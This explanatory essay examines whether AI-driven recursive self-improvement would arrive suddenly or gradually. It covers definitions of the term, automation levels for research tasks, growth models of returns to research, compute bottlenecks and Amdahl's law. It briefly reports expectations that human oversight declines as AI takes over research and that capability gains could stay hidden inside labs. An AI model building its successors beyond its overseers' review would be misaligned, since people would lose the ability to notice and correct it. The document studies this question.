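# Recursive self-improvement in AI development: is there a sharp threshold, and how could labs report how much of their progress is due to AI?

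## What is recursive self-improvement, and what does AI research consist of?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps build better AI, which in turn helps more. In the strict sense, an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. The idea dates to the 1960s and remained speculative for decades. It is now a practical question because the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, use these models for a growing share of their research and engineering.

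People disagree about whether the change from research that people do with AI's help to research that AI runs alone happens suddenly, at some threshold, or gradually. They also disagree about how to measure AI's contribution. A lab that credits AI with some share of its progress needs to define that share, and outsiders need a way to check the figure.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Participants expected human oversight to decline as AI takes on more of the research, because there would be fewer results that people can follow and less time to review them. They also expected faster progress to leave companies, governments and the public less time to notice new capabilities and respond. Labs often use new models internally before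 releasing them, so progress could accelerate greatly inside a company with few visible effects outside it.

### Good's argument and the two senses of the term

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. According to the paper's own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964, so later writers give the paper different dates.

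Good's argument begins with a machine that already beats people at everything. It does not cover the current period of AI development, in which AI does some of the work and people do the rest. It also does not establish how fast machines would improve, because each one might improve on the last by a smaller margin. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers named a premise that would fill this gap, the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists this thesis alongside several dozen other definitions published since Good's, most of which no later author adopted.

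The phrase "recursive self-improvement" caught on, and its meaning broadened. Eliezer Yudkowsky used it in 2007 for a "seed AI" that understands and modifies itself. By 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which a system can design its own successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of the labs speeds up and the speedup compounds. Many people use the term even more loosely, for any feedback from AI into AI development. Any programmer who uses a model to write training code supplies such feedback. The prosaic version also requires the speedup to compound, which is a claim about rates that could turn out to be false.

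In *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Los Angeles Times, September 2026), Huamani and Ortutay of the Associated Press found the leading companies divided in the same way. Some count any feedback from AI on model improvement as RSI, and others reserve the term for AI that pursues improvement fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told them that a kind of RSI has been going on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, described autonomous RSI as AI that designs its next version, then the one after that, and so on. Elon Musk said in March that each of xAI's Grok models "is built by the one before it" but that the process was not yet fully automated, so his description fits the loose definition of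 RSI but not the strict one.

Some public disagreements about whether RSI has begun are therefore about what the term means. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote of the strict version in *When AI builds itself*, "We are not there yet". The same month, OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, a statement *RSI Is the New AGI* includes among the industry's reactions. Both statements can be true of the same technology. The choice of definition also affects policy, which is why Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak from strong recursion. It opposes letting AI control the development of its successors with little practical oversight, but also warns against rules that would treat all use of AI to improve AI, a longstanding practice, as the same danger.

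Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same terms. Thickstun thinks that past attempts to have models train and improve other models brought minor gains and no big creative leaps, while Aguirre thinks the companies are now much closer to such leaps. Toner and colleagues found a similar split at their workshop. Some observers see the present use of AI as the early stages of Good's loop, and others see it as closer to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

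The researcher Ajeya Cotra's milestones, which Cunningham also collects, help clarify this disagreement because they are defined by what would happen if either the people or the AI were removed from a field. At "adequacy", AI can just barely keep the field producing output without people. At "parity", removing the AI would slow the field more than removing all the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would raise productivity. A lab could make substantial progress toward parity while its staff still disagreed about whether to call the process RSI.

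### How a frontier model is made

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a simplified account of how a lab develops a model in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The lab first builds a large computer. It then pretrains a model on a very large body of data, teaching it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Finally, to draw out the abilities that pretraining created, it uses techniques such as fine-tuning (more training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results).

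A great deal of experimental work surrounds each of these stages. Anthropic describes most progress as incremental, with staff scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Tracking how much of this work AI does requires a list of the tasks. Economists who study automation usually take theirs from O\*NET, a US government database of about 1,000 occupations, but its entry for computer research scientists contains items as broad as analysing problems "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, offers a finer list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It contains more than sixty tasks, and Epoch split a task wherever its parts might plausibly be automated at very different times. The tasks fall into six phases, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) calls decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

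To see how the phases connect, suppose a team at a lab believes that a new way of scoring a model's answers would improve reinforcement learning.

- **Decide.** The team chooses whether this idea deserves computing time ahead of its rivals.
- **Design.** It plans a comparison between the old scoring and the new one on a small model, and picks the benchmark that will count as evidence.
- **Build.** It writes the code for the experiment and the practice tasks on which the model will train. One lab employee at the Georgetown workshop described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand such training environments, far more than one person could have made.
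- **Run.** It starts the training, watches for faults and restores the run when something fails. Epoch AI also places the upkeep of the computing clusters in this phase, along with the systems that serve models to the public.
- **Analyse.** It works out whether a higher score reflects a better method or an accident of the test.
- **Communicate.** It writes a memo of the main findings, and someone uses the memo to decide what to try next.

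AI contributes more to some of these phases than to others. Toner and colleagues divide the work into the tasks of research engineers, such as implementing experiments and fixing bugs, and those of research scientists, such as forming hypotheses and allocating compute. They found AI most useful for engineering tasks, especially coding. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) had already identified coding and debugging as the tasks where AI could speed up research most. By mid-2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to choose. In one project that April, Claude-based agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools) proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared the findings with one another,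 while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules beforehand.

How much the remaining gap matters depends on what one takes research to be. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from the premise that much of AI research is software engineering: finding optimisations, testing changes to training, and building interfaces. On that view, AI can already do much of the work. Anthropic acknowledges the objection that choosing what to work on may matter most. Counting tasks cannot settle this, because a count gives a decision that redirects a year of work the same weight as a routine repair.

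### Inputs, and the difference between better software and more computing power

Accounts of AI progress, such as *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023), commonly name three drivers: compute (the computing power for training, testing and running models), data and algorithms. But algorithms are a product of research, so labour replaces them in a list of research inputs, and that labour is now both human and AI.

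GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that thousands of people work on frontier AI research, and argues that automation could add the equivalent of millions more because a lab can copy an AI system and run the copies in parallel. The copies still need compute, and a lab with a fixed amount has to divide it among the agents that propose and code experiments, the experiments themselves, and the training of the next large model. Anthropic similarly writes that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses compute. Labs also use models at very large scale to filter training data and grade answers.

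Progress can come from spending more on these inputs or from using them better. Software progress means getting more capability from the same amount of compute, through better algorithms, data and training methods. A common way to combine the two is "effective compute":

effective compute = software efficiency × physical compute

Suppose a lab finds a method that reaches last year's performance with half the compute, which doubles its software efficiency. If it also buys four times as many chips of the same kind, its effective compute rises eightfold. One of those three doublings came from software and two came from hardware, but someone who saw only the improved model could not tell how many came from each.

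This distinction matters for RSI because the two kinds of progress face different limits. More physical compute requires factories, electricity and money, which AI researchers cannot produce by writing code, whereas a lab can deploy better software on the chips it already owns. In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett described the extreme case, a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve their own algorithms on a fixed stock of compute. The same chips could then run more of these AI researchers, which would find further improvements. The loop might not sustain itself, particularly if each new improvement takes more experiments to find than the last.

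Observers disagree about how much of recent AI progress comes from using compute more efficiently and how much from spending more on it. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote in a personal comment, reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large component of the recent acceleration. Sceptics whose views Hyperdimensional reports counter that Anthropic's gains seem to follow its spending on compute, which is growing even faster. Even separating the two cleanly would not show how much AI contributed, because efficiency gains can also come from people writing better software.

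### Six levels of automation

Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. Anthropic has since adopted the scale for its own reporting, with the labels AL0 to AL5, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. The right-hand column below shows what each of the six levels means for one task from the "run" phase, dealing with a training run that keeps crashing.

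| Level | What AI does | The crashing training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | An engineer reads the logs, finds the fault and repairs it. |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional convenience that leaves the work as it was | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means. |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | A model summarises the logs and drafts a patch. The engineer makes the diagnosis and checks each line. |
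| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | The engineer lists possible causes. An agent tests them and writes a fix for the one the engineer picks. |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises and approves | The engineer asks an agent to find out why the run crashes. The agent isolates the cause and tests a repair, which the engineer approves. |
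| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the fault, repairs it, checks the result and restarts the run. Nobody asked it to. |

A real case from Anthropic resembles the AL4 row. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally have expected it to take two to three days. However, a person had recognised the incident and assigned it to Claude.

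A lab could reach AL4 on every task on the list and still need people to start each task and approve its result, so the overall pace would depend partly on how fast people can do that. Full automation requires AL5 in all six phases, including "decide".

Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective and that nobody yet knows which tasks AI would have to take over to set off an intelligence explosion. It also notes that the list describes work as people do it, and that some of this work may disappear. For example, AI systems doing the research might share results in other ways and not need the memo.

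*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026), from the research organisation RAND, proposes a separate taxonomy for activity related to RSI. Its survey of the field in October found that AI systems already automate significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

At the end of 2026, labs use agents in every phase of AI research, most heavily to write code and run experiments. Anthropic placed 26% of its research and development at AL4 in August, and OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in September, but no lab reports a research process that runs without people.

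## Under what conditions would the feedback loop run away?

A software-only loop accelerates only if the AI workforce running on a fixed stock of chips grows faster than the research gets harder. Research tends to get harder because researchers find the easiest improvements early.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, uses a toy example to show when the loop would run away. A single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double its efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take three papers and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Research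 gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates in the second because each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before. Eth and Davidson call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

### The growth model

Most quantitative work on this question uses a growth model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technology in general. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. In slightly different notation, the model is:

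g = k · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of software, g is its growth rate, R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research runs in parallel. Doubling research effort doubles g when λ = 1, but less than doubles it when λ is below 1, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

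While people do the research, R grows only as fast as labs can expand their teams. Full automation on a fixed stock of compute ties R to A instead, because the same chips do twice as much research when software efficiency doubles. Replacing R with A in the equation gives:

g ∝ A^(λ−β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant and software improves exponentially. If λ is smaller, software keeps improving but its growth rate falls. The ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to research, therefore has a threshold at 1. The value of r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

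Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. The table shows the consequences when λ = 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.05 | 0.97 | 4.5 months | 4.3 years |
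| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 8.3 months | 5.9 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 29 months | 12.3 years |

At r = 1.2, an endless series of doublings would fit into about 9.2 times the first doubling time, or 4.6 years. Taken literally, the equation makes software infinitely good on a definite date, but real software would reach physical limits before then. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include such a limit by lowering r a little with every doubling until it reaches zero. They place the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the software that first automates AI research. They base part of this range on a comparison between the computation needed to train such a system and the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and acknowledge that much of the rest is guesswork.

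Values of r just above and just below 1 would be hard to tell apart for a long time. The first four doublings take about 23 months at r = 1.05 and about 25 months at r = 0.95. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending partly on the model sizes and training stages covered. With measurements that uncertain, nobody could reliably detect a change of 3% or 4% in the length of each doubling. The threshold is sharp in that the long-run outcomes above and below it are completely different, but r could cross 1 without any visible event.

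Progress could be fast for a year or so even while it is slowing down. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They consider this roughly comparable to the current yearly gain from software and hardware combined.

Even above the threshold, nearly all of the extra speed in the median case of Davidson and Houlden's simulations comes from an initial jump. They assume that full automation gives a lab the equivalent of 30 copies of every researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, which immediately makes software progress eight times faster in the median case. The later acceleration is mild. At the median r of 1.2, each doubling at first takes about 97% as long as the one before, because they assume that parallel researchers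 duplicate work and that a shortage of experiments limits what extra labour can achieve. The acceleration ends when r has fallen to 1, a sixth of the way to the limit. Across all their simulations, they put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in under one year at about 60%, and of more than ten years' worth at about 20%. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not put much faith in the specific numbers.

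A single value of r also hides differences between kinds of software. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, particularly where a computer can easily check the result. Some of those parts have limited room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches 50% of the chip's maximum speed, further work can at most double its speed. Rapid progress on such parts would produce an acceleration that ends when the remaining parts become the bottleneck. The acceleration could also be narrow, with AI getting much better at optimising algorithms but not at other economically useful work.

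### Estimates of the returns to research

When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Researchers can therefore estimate r from historical data, before AI does all the research. Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated it for several fields of software. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) added an estimate for language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026), a GovAI paper, gives the most recent estimate and compares the published ones.

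| Estimate | Basis | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

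Only the range for language models is entirely above 1, and that estimate does not account for a shortage of compute. The chess estimate uses the richest data, with 255 measurements of the open-source program Stockfish and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. But Stockfish improved largely through methods different from those used to develop today's leading models. Eth and Davidson report central estimates of 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems, and consider all of them less relevant to frontier AI than computer vision.

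The ranges probably understate the uncertainty, because each depends on a choice of what to count as research effort. For chess, Erdil and colleagues could have counted the people working on leading chess programs, or everyone working on game-playing software. A narrow count often grows much faster when a field is new, which would lower r. Estimates of r also assume that research effort caused the progress. When they tested the model on US productivity from 1948 to 2014, a period when researcher numbers and productivity rose almost in step, the data could not rule out that adding researchers had no effect.

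Several of the estimates share the same evidence, so their agreement on values near 1 is weaker support than it appears. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy, uses a default of about 1.25 that it takes from Erdil and colleagues. Davidson and Houlden start from the same group's figure of 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it five times:

- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training can produce more capable models as well as cheaper ones.
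- They raise it to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better prompts.
- They lower it to 3, because compute for experiments would no longer be growing.
- They lower it to 1.7, because researchers could no longer collect the easy gains that appear at each new scale of hardware.
- They lower it to 1.2, because returns probably decline as software approaches its limits.

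Each step is a judgement, and some affect the result enough to change the conclusion. Without the initial doubling, for example, the result would be below 1.

Tadepalli questions a more basic assumption of the standard model, that enough weak researchers can do the work of one exceptional researcher. Tadepalli instead divides AI progress into efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of compute yields on tasks AI can already do, and capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of compute has to cover more tasks without supplying more AI labour. Runaway progress requires returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability.

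In this version of the model, whether the loop runs away depends on how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks, and full automation is not required at any particular moment. Tadepalli estimates that rate from METR's measurements of time horizon (the length of task a model can complete) and an assumption about how research work divides between short and long tasks. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. The return on efficiency is the 1.07 in the table, which is yearly growth in efficiency (0.92) divided by growth in research staff (0.86), both on a logarithmic scale.

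Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence. A more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker return in 80% of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined. Cunningham and colleagues likewise list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the labs among the biggest unknowns.

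Their own model relaxes another assumption in the derivation above, that doubling software efficiency also doubles research effort. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The loop sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better software > 1

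Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. They estimate that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency (one natural-log unit) adds about 6.5 ECI points. On these estimates, each point would have to raise research effort by about 15% for the feedback loop to run away.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the gain the loop needs to sustain itself, about 15% per point, with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff more recently estimated that Claude multiplied their output by four. If that whole gain came with the 16 points, each point added about 9%, or about 0.6 of the required gain. At 15% per point, output would have grown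 more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point is rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining in the near future.

These results are compatible with Tadepalli's because Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually run away if recent trends continued, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself.

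### Compute as a bottleneck

Tadepalli's model covers the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out the compute their experiments use. AI research depends heavily on experiments, and in a software-only loop the compute for them does not grow. How much this matters depends on how easily labour and experimental compute can replace each other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which a firm raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Economists call inputs complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

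Suppose labour and experiments carry equal weight in research, and the supply of experiments stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, even unlimited labour can at most double research effort. The maximum is about fivefold at 0.7 and about 500-fold at 0.9, and there is no maximum at 1 or above. An elasticity below 1 therefore stops the loop eventually, but if it is only slightly below 1, the gain before then might be very large.

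Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how the condition for runaway progress in the growth model depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is still r > 1. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed 1. If it is below 1, progress runs away only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

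In the middle case, Ho and Whitfill give compute about two-thirds of the weight in research and labour the other third. This cuts the returns they estimate from AI lab data about threefold, to below 1. They reach this conclusion without assuming that labour and compute are complements.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that research labour and experimental compute are probably complements. They acknowledge that they knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research itself, but they cite an estimate of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. They calculate that a similar value in AI research would end a software-only loop before efficiency had improved tenfold. They also observe that, of the software fields they compare, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and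 the fastest software progress. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how far labour could replace them.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the firms used much more compute per employee. From the size of this response, they got an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

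The alternative specification counts experiments near the size of a leading model instead of raw compute. It divides each firm's research compute by the compute used to train its models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

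The two specifications disagree because they make opposite assumptions about whether useful experiments must grow as frontier training runs do. Whitfill and Wu see evidence for each. The raw-compute version uses somewhat better data. But if it were correct, adding the size of frontier training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result, and doing so changed the result completely.

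The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every firm used a third as much for research as for training each year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu's assumption implies 75%. The error would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but any change in it over the decade would distort the results. Whitfill and Wu's employee counts also include staff who do no research.

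People who expect the loop to overcome this bottleneck argue that AI researchers would get more from each experiment. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson called expensive experiments the strongest objection to a sudden acceleration, though not a decisive one. With abundant AI labour, a lab could look for bugs before starting a run, watch it constantly, stop it once the answer was clear, and spend far longer analysing the results.

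Eth and Davidson add that small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Labs could also shift towards work that needs fewer large experiments, such as fine-tuning, prompting and building tools around a model. As software becomes more efficient, each experiment of a given size needs less compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them.

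Running experiments with less compute does not solve the problem if useful experiments have to keep up with the frontier. An efficiency gain that reduces the compute an experiment needs also lets the lab train a larger leading model, which raises the size of the next useful experiment. Whitfill and Wu show that learning from smaller experiments raises research effort but does not change the conditions for runaway progress if the advantage stays constant. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments to large models, and no study has yet measured whether they do. Ho and Whitfill propose testing such questions directly, for instance by randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams.

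Fixed compute could also limit the training of new models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent algorithmic progress in pretraining has been about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms would not raise capability until a lab had enough compute to use them. Historical estimates of r come from years in which compute grew rapidly, so they may overstate what a software-only loop would achieve. Davidson and Houlden cut their estimate from 3 to 1.7 to try to correct for this.

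Training also takes months, which delays each turn of the loop. Davidson replies that a lab with very rapid software progress could give up some of that progress to shorten its training runs. If its algorithms had improved 10,000-fold, it could train for one month instead of three and lose only a factor of three of that gain.

### What chips would add

The assumption of fixed compute isolates the effect of software, but labs are acquiring chips quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Labs can use more chips to run both more AI researchers and more experiments, so growing compute can keep progress fast even when r is below 1.

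A feedback loop too weak to run away by itself (r < 1) can still multiply the effect of added compute. In the growth model, if AI does all the research and compute grows at a steady rate, software eventually grows at r/(1−r) times that rate. At r = 0.8, software grows four times as fast as compute instead of slowing down indefinitely. This calculation treats AI labour as the only input to research, so a shortage of experiments would reduce the effect.

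AI could also improve chips. Eth and Davidson report an earlier estimate by Davidson that r has historically been about 7 for computing hardware, and was about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. Both figures are well above most estimates for software. They may be too high, because they credit research with gains that came partly from manufacturing experience and economies of scale. A hardware loop would still be slower than a software loop, because a new chip design has no effect until factories produce it. Erdil and Barnett argue that AI could speed up production substantially only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably also in the industries that supply that chain.

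Better AI can also lead to more compute by bringing in money. A more capable model earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which the lab can spend on chips to train the next one. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens within individual firms. In their extended model, the strengths of the software and economic loops add up, and progress accelerates by itself if the total exceeds 1. The combined loop could therefore run away even if the software loop had a strength of only 0.6.

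It is unknown whether the wider economic loop would run away, because economic loops depend on quantities for which there is little direct evidence, such as how much a given gain in capability raises output. Shortages of power or capital, and public opposition, could also limit the supply of compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Because the wider loop depends on construction, energy and investment, outsiders would have a better chance of seeing it develop than they would with a software loop inside a single lab.

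## Will the change come as a step or a slope?

Most models of the feedback loop start from full automation, when AI does all the research, but labs approach that point one task at a time. Whether progress accelerates suddenly or gradually along the way depends on how much each newly automated task speeds up research overall, and on what happens to the last few tasks that people still do.

### Amdahl's law

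In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a program runs when a computer can speed up only part of it. The same reasoning applies to research:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and s is AI's speed on that part relative to people's. People do the rest at their old pace. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI takes over 90 of them, working 100 times as fast as people. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9 and the other 10 remain, so the project takes 10.9 days, about nine times as fast as before.

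| Share of work automated (f) | Speedup if s = 10 | Speedup if s = 100 | Speedup if s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Steady automation can therefore produce a late, steep acceleration. If a lab automates another tenth of its work every year and s = 100, the speedup is 9.2 after nine years and 100 after ten, an elevenfold jump in the final year. With s = 10, the speedup slightly less than doubles in that year. In both cases, the remaining human work limits the pace until it is automated, and the size of the jump then depends on how fast AI does the rest of the work.

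The three columns differ little up to 80% automation, so a lab that measures a fourfold or fivefold speedup cannot tell from that figure alone whether a jump will follow.

The value of s varies between tasks. In the incident with the crashing training jobs, Claude was roughly ten times as fast as a person. Anthropic also reports that Claude shipped more than 800 bug fixes in April 2026. The engineer in charge thought these would have taken a person four years, which would make Claude closer to fifty times as fast. Many copies of a model can fix separate bugs at the same time, but they cannot do much to shorten a search in which each test depends on the result of the last. Tasks at AL4 count only partly towards f, because they still take some of a person's time.

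METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) combines Amdahl's law with a growth model. It deliberately assumes that AI never takes over all of the work. The automated share follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% as effective compute grows. If AI's part takes almost no time, the speedup of research labour comes to:

speedup = 1 + (E / E₅₀)^v

E is the effective compute of the best AI, E₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and v measures how readily extra capability turns into automation. The curve has no jump. On METR's range for v, effective compute has to grow by a factor of between 4.5 and 67 to raise automation from 50% to 73%, where the speedup is 3.7. Three further increases by the same factor raise automation to 88%, 95% and 98%, and the speedup to 8.4, 21 and 56.

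These speedups apply only to labour, and experiments also need compute. METR gives labour between 12% and 35% of the weight in research, so on its assumptions a hundredfold gain in labour would multiply research output by between 1.6 and 5. Even so, the median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032, and most simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times the original research output by 2035. Growth in compute contributes more to that increase than growth in labour. The simulations show that a change can be both gradual and very large, although their parameters are educated guesses and METR notes that the work took about 15 hours.

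A different assumption about the last few tasks turns the slope into a step. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, lets its curve for coding level off at 105% instead of 100%, so that AI does all the coding at some finite level of capability. The group explained in an August 2026 update that a ceiling of exactly 100% would mean people always do some important coding tasks better than AI, which it considers unrealistic.

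Suppose both curves applied to all research labour. When METR's curve is at 88%, the other is at about 92%, giving speedups of 8 and 13. After effective compute increases by the same factor once more, METR's curve reaches 95% and a speedup of 21. The other reaches 100%, so people no longer limit the pace and the speedup jumps to s, whatever its value. The two curves would be hard to tell apart using measurements taken shortly before that point.

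### New tasks, review and judgement

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie" model in which researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Suppose that automation creates new human work, such as checking AI's results, equal to 5% of the original working time. With s = 100, automating 90% of the original work then gives a speedup of about 6 instead of 9, and automating all of it gives about 17 instead of 100. Progress could still be very fast, but people would remain central to it, and automating the original tasks would not cause a sudden jump.

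Labs may also automate the new tasks that humans take on, so the future human role depends on whether they do so faster than new tasks appear. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether human researchers keep having to take on new types of work that are hard for AI, which would be evidence of a lasting role for them.

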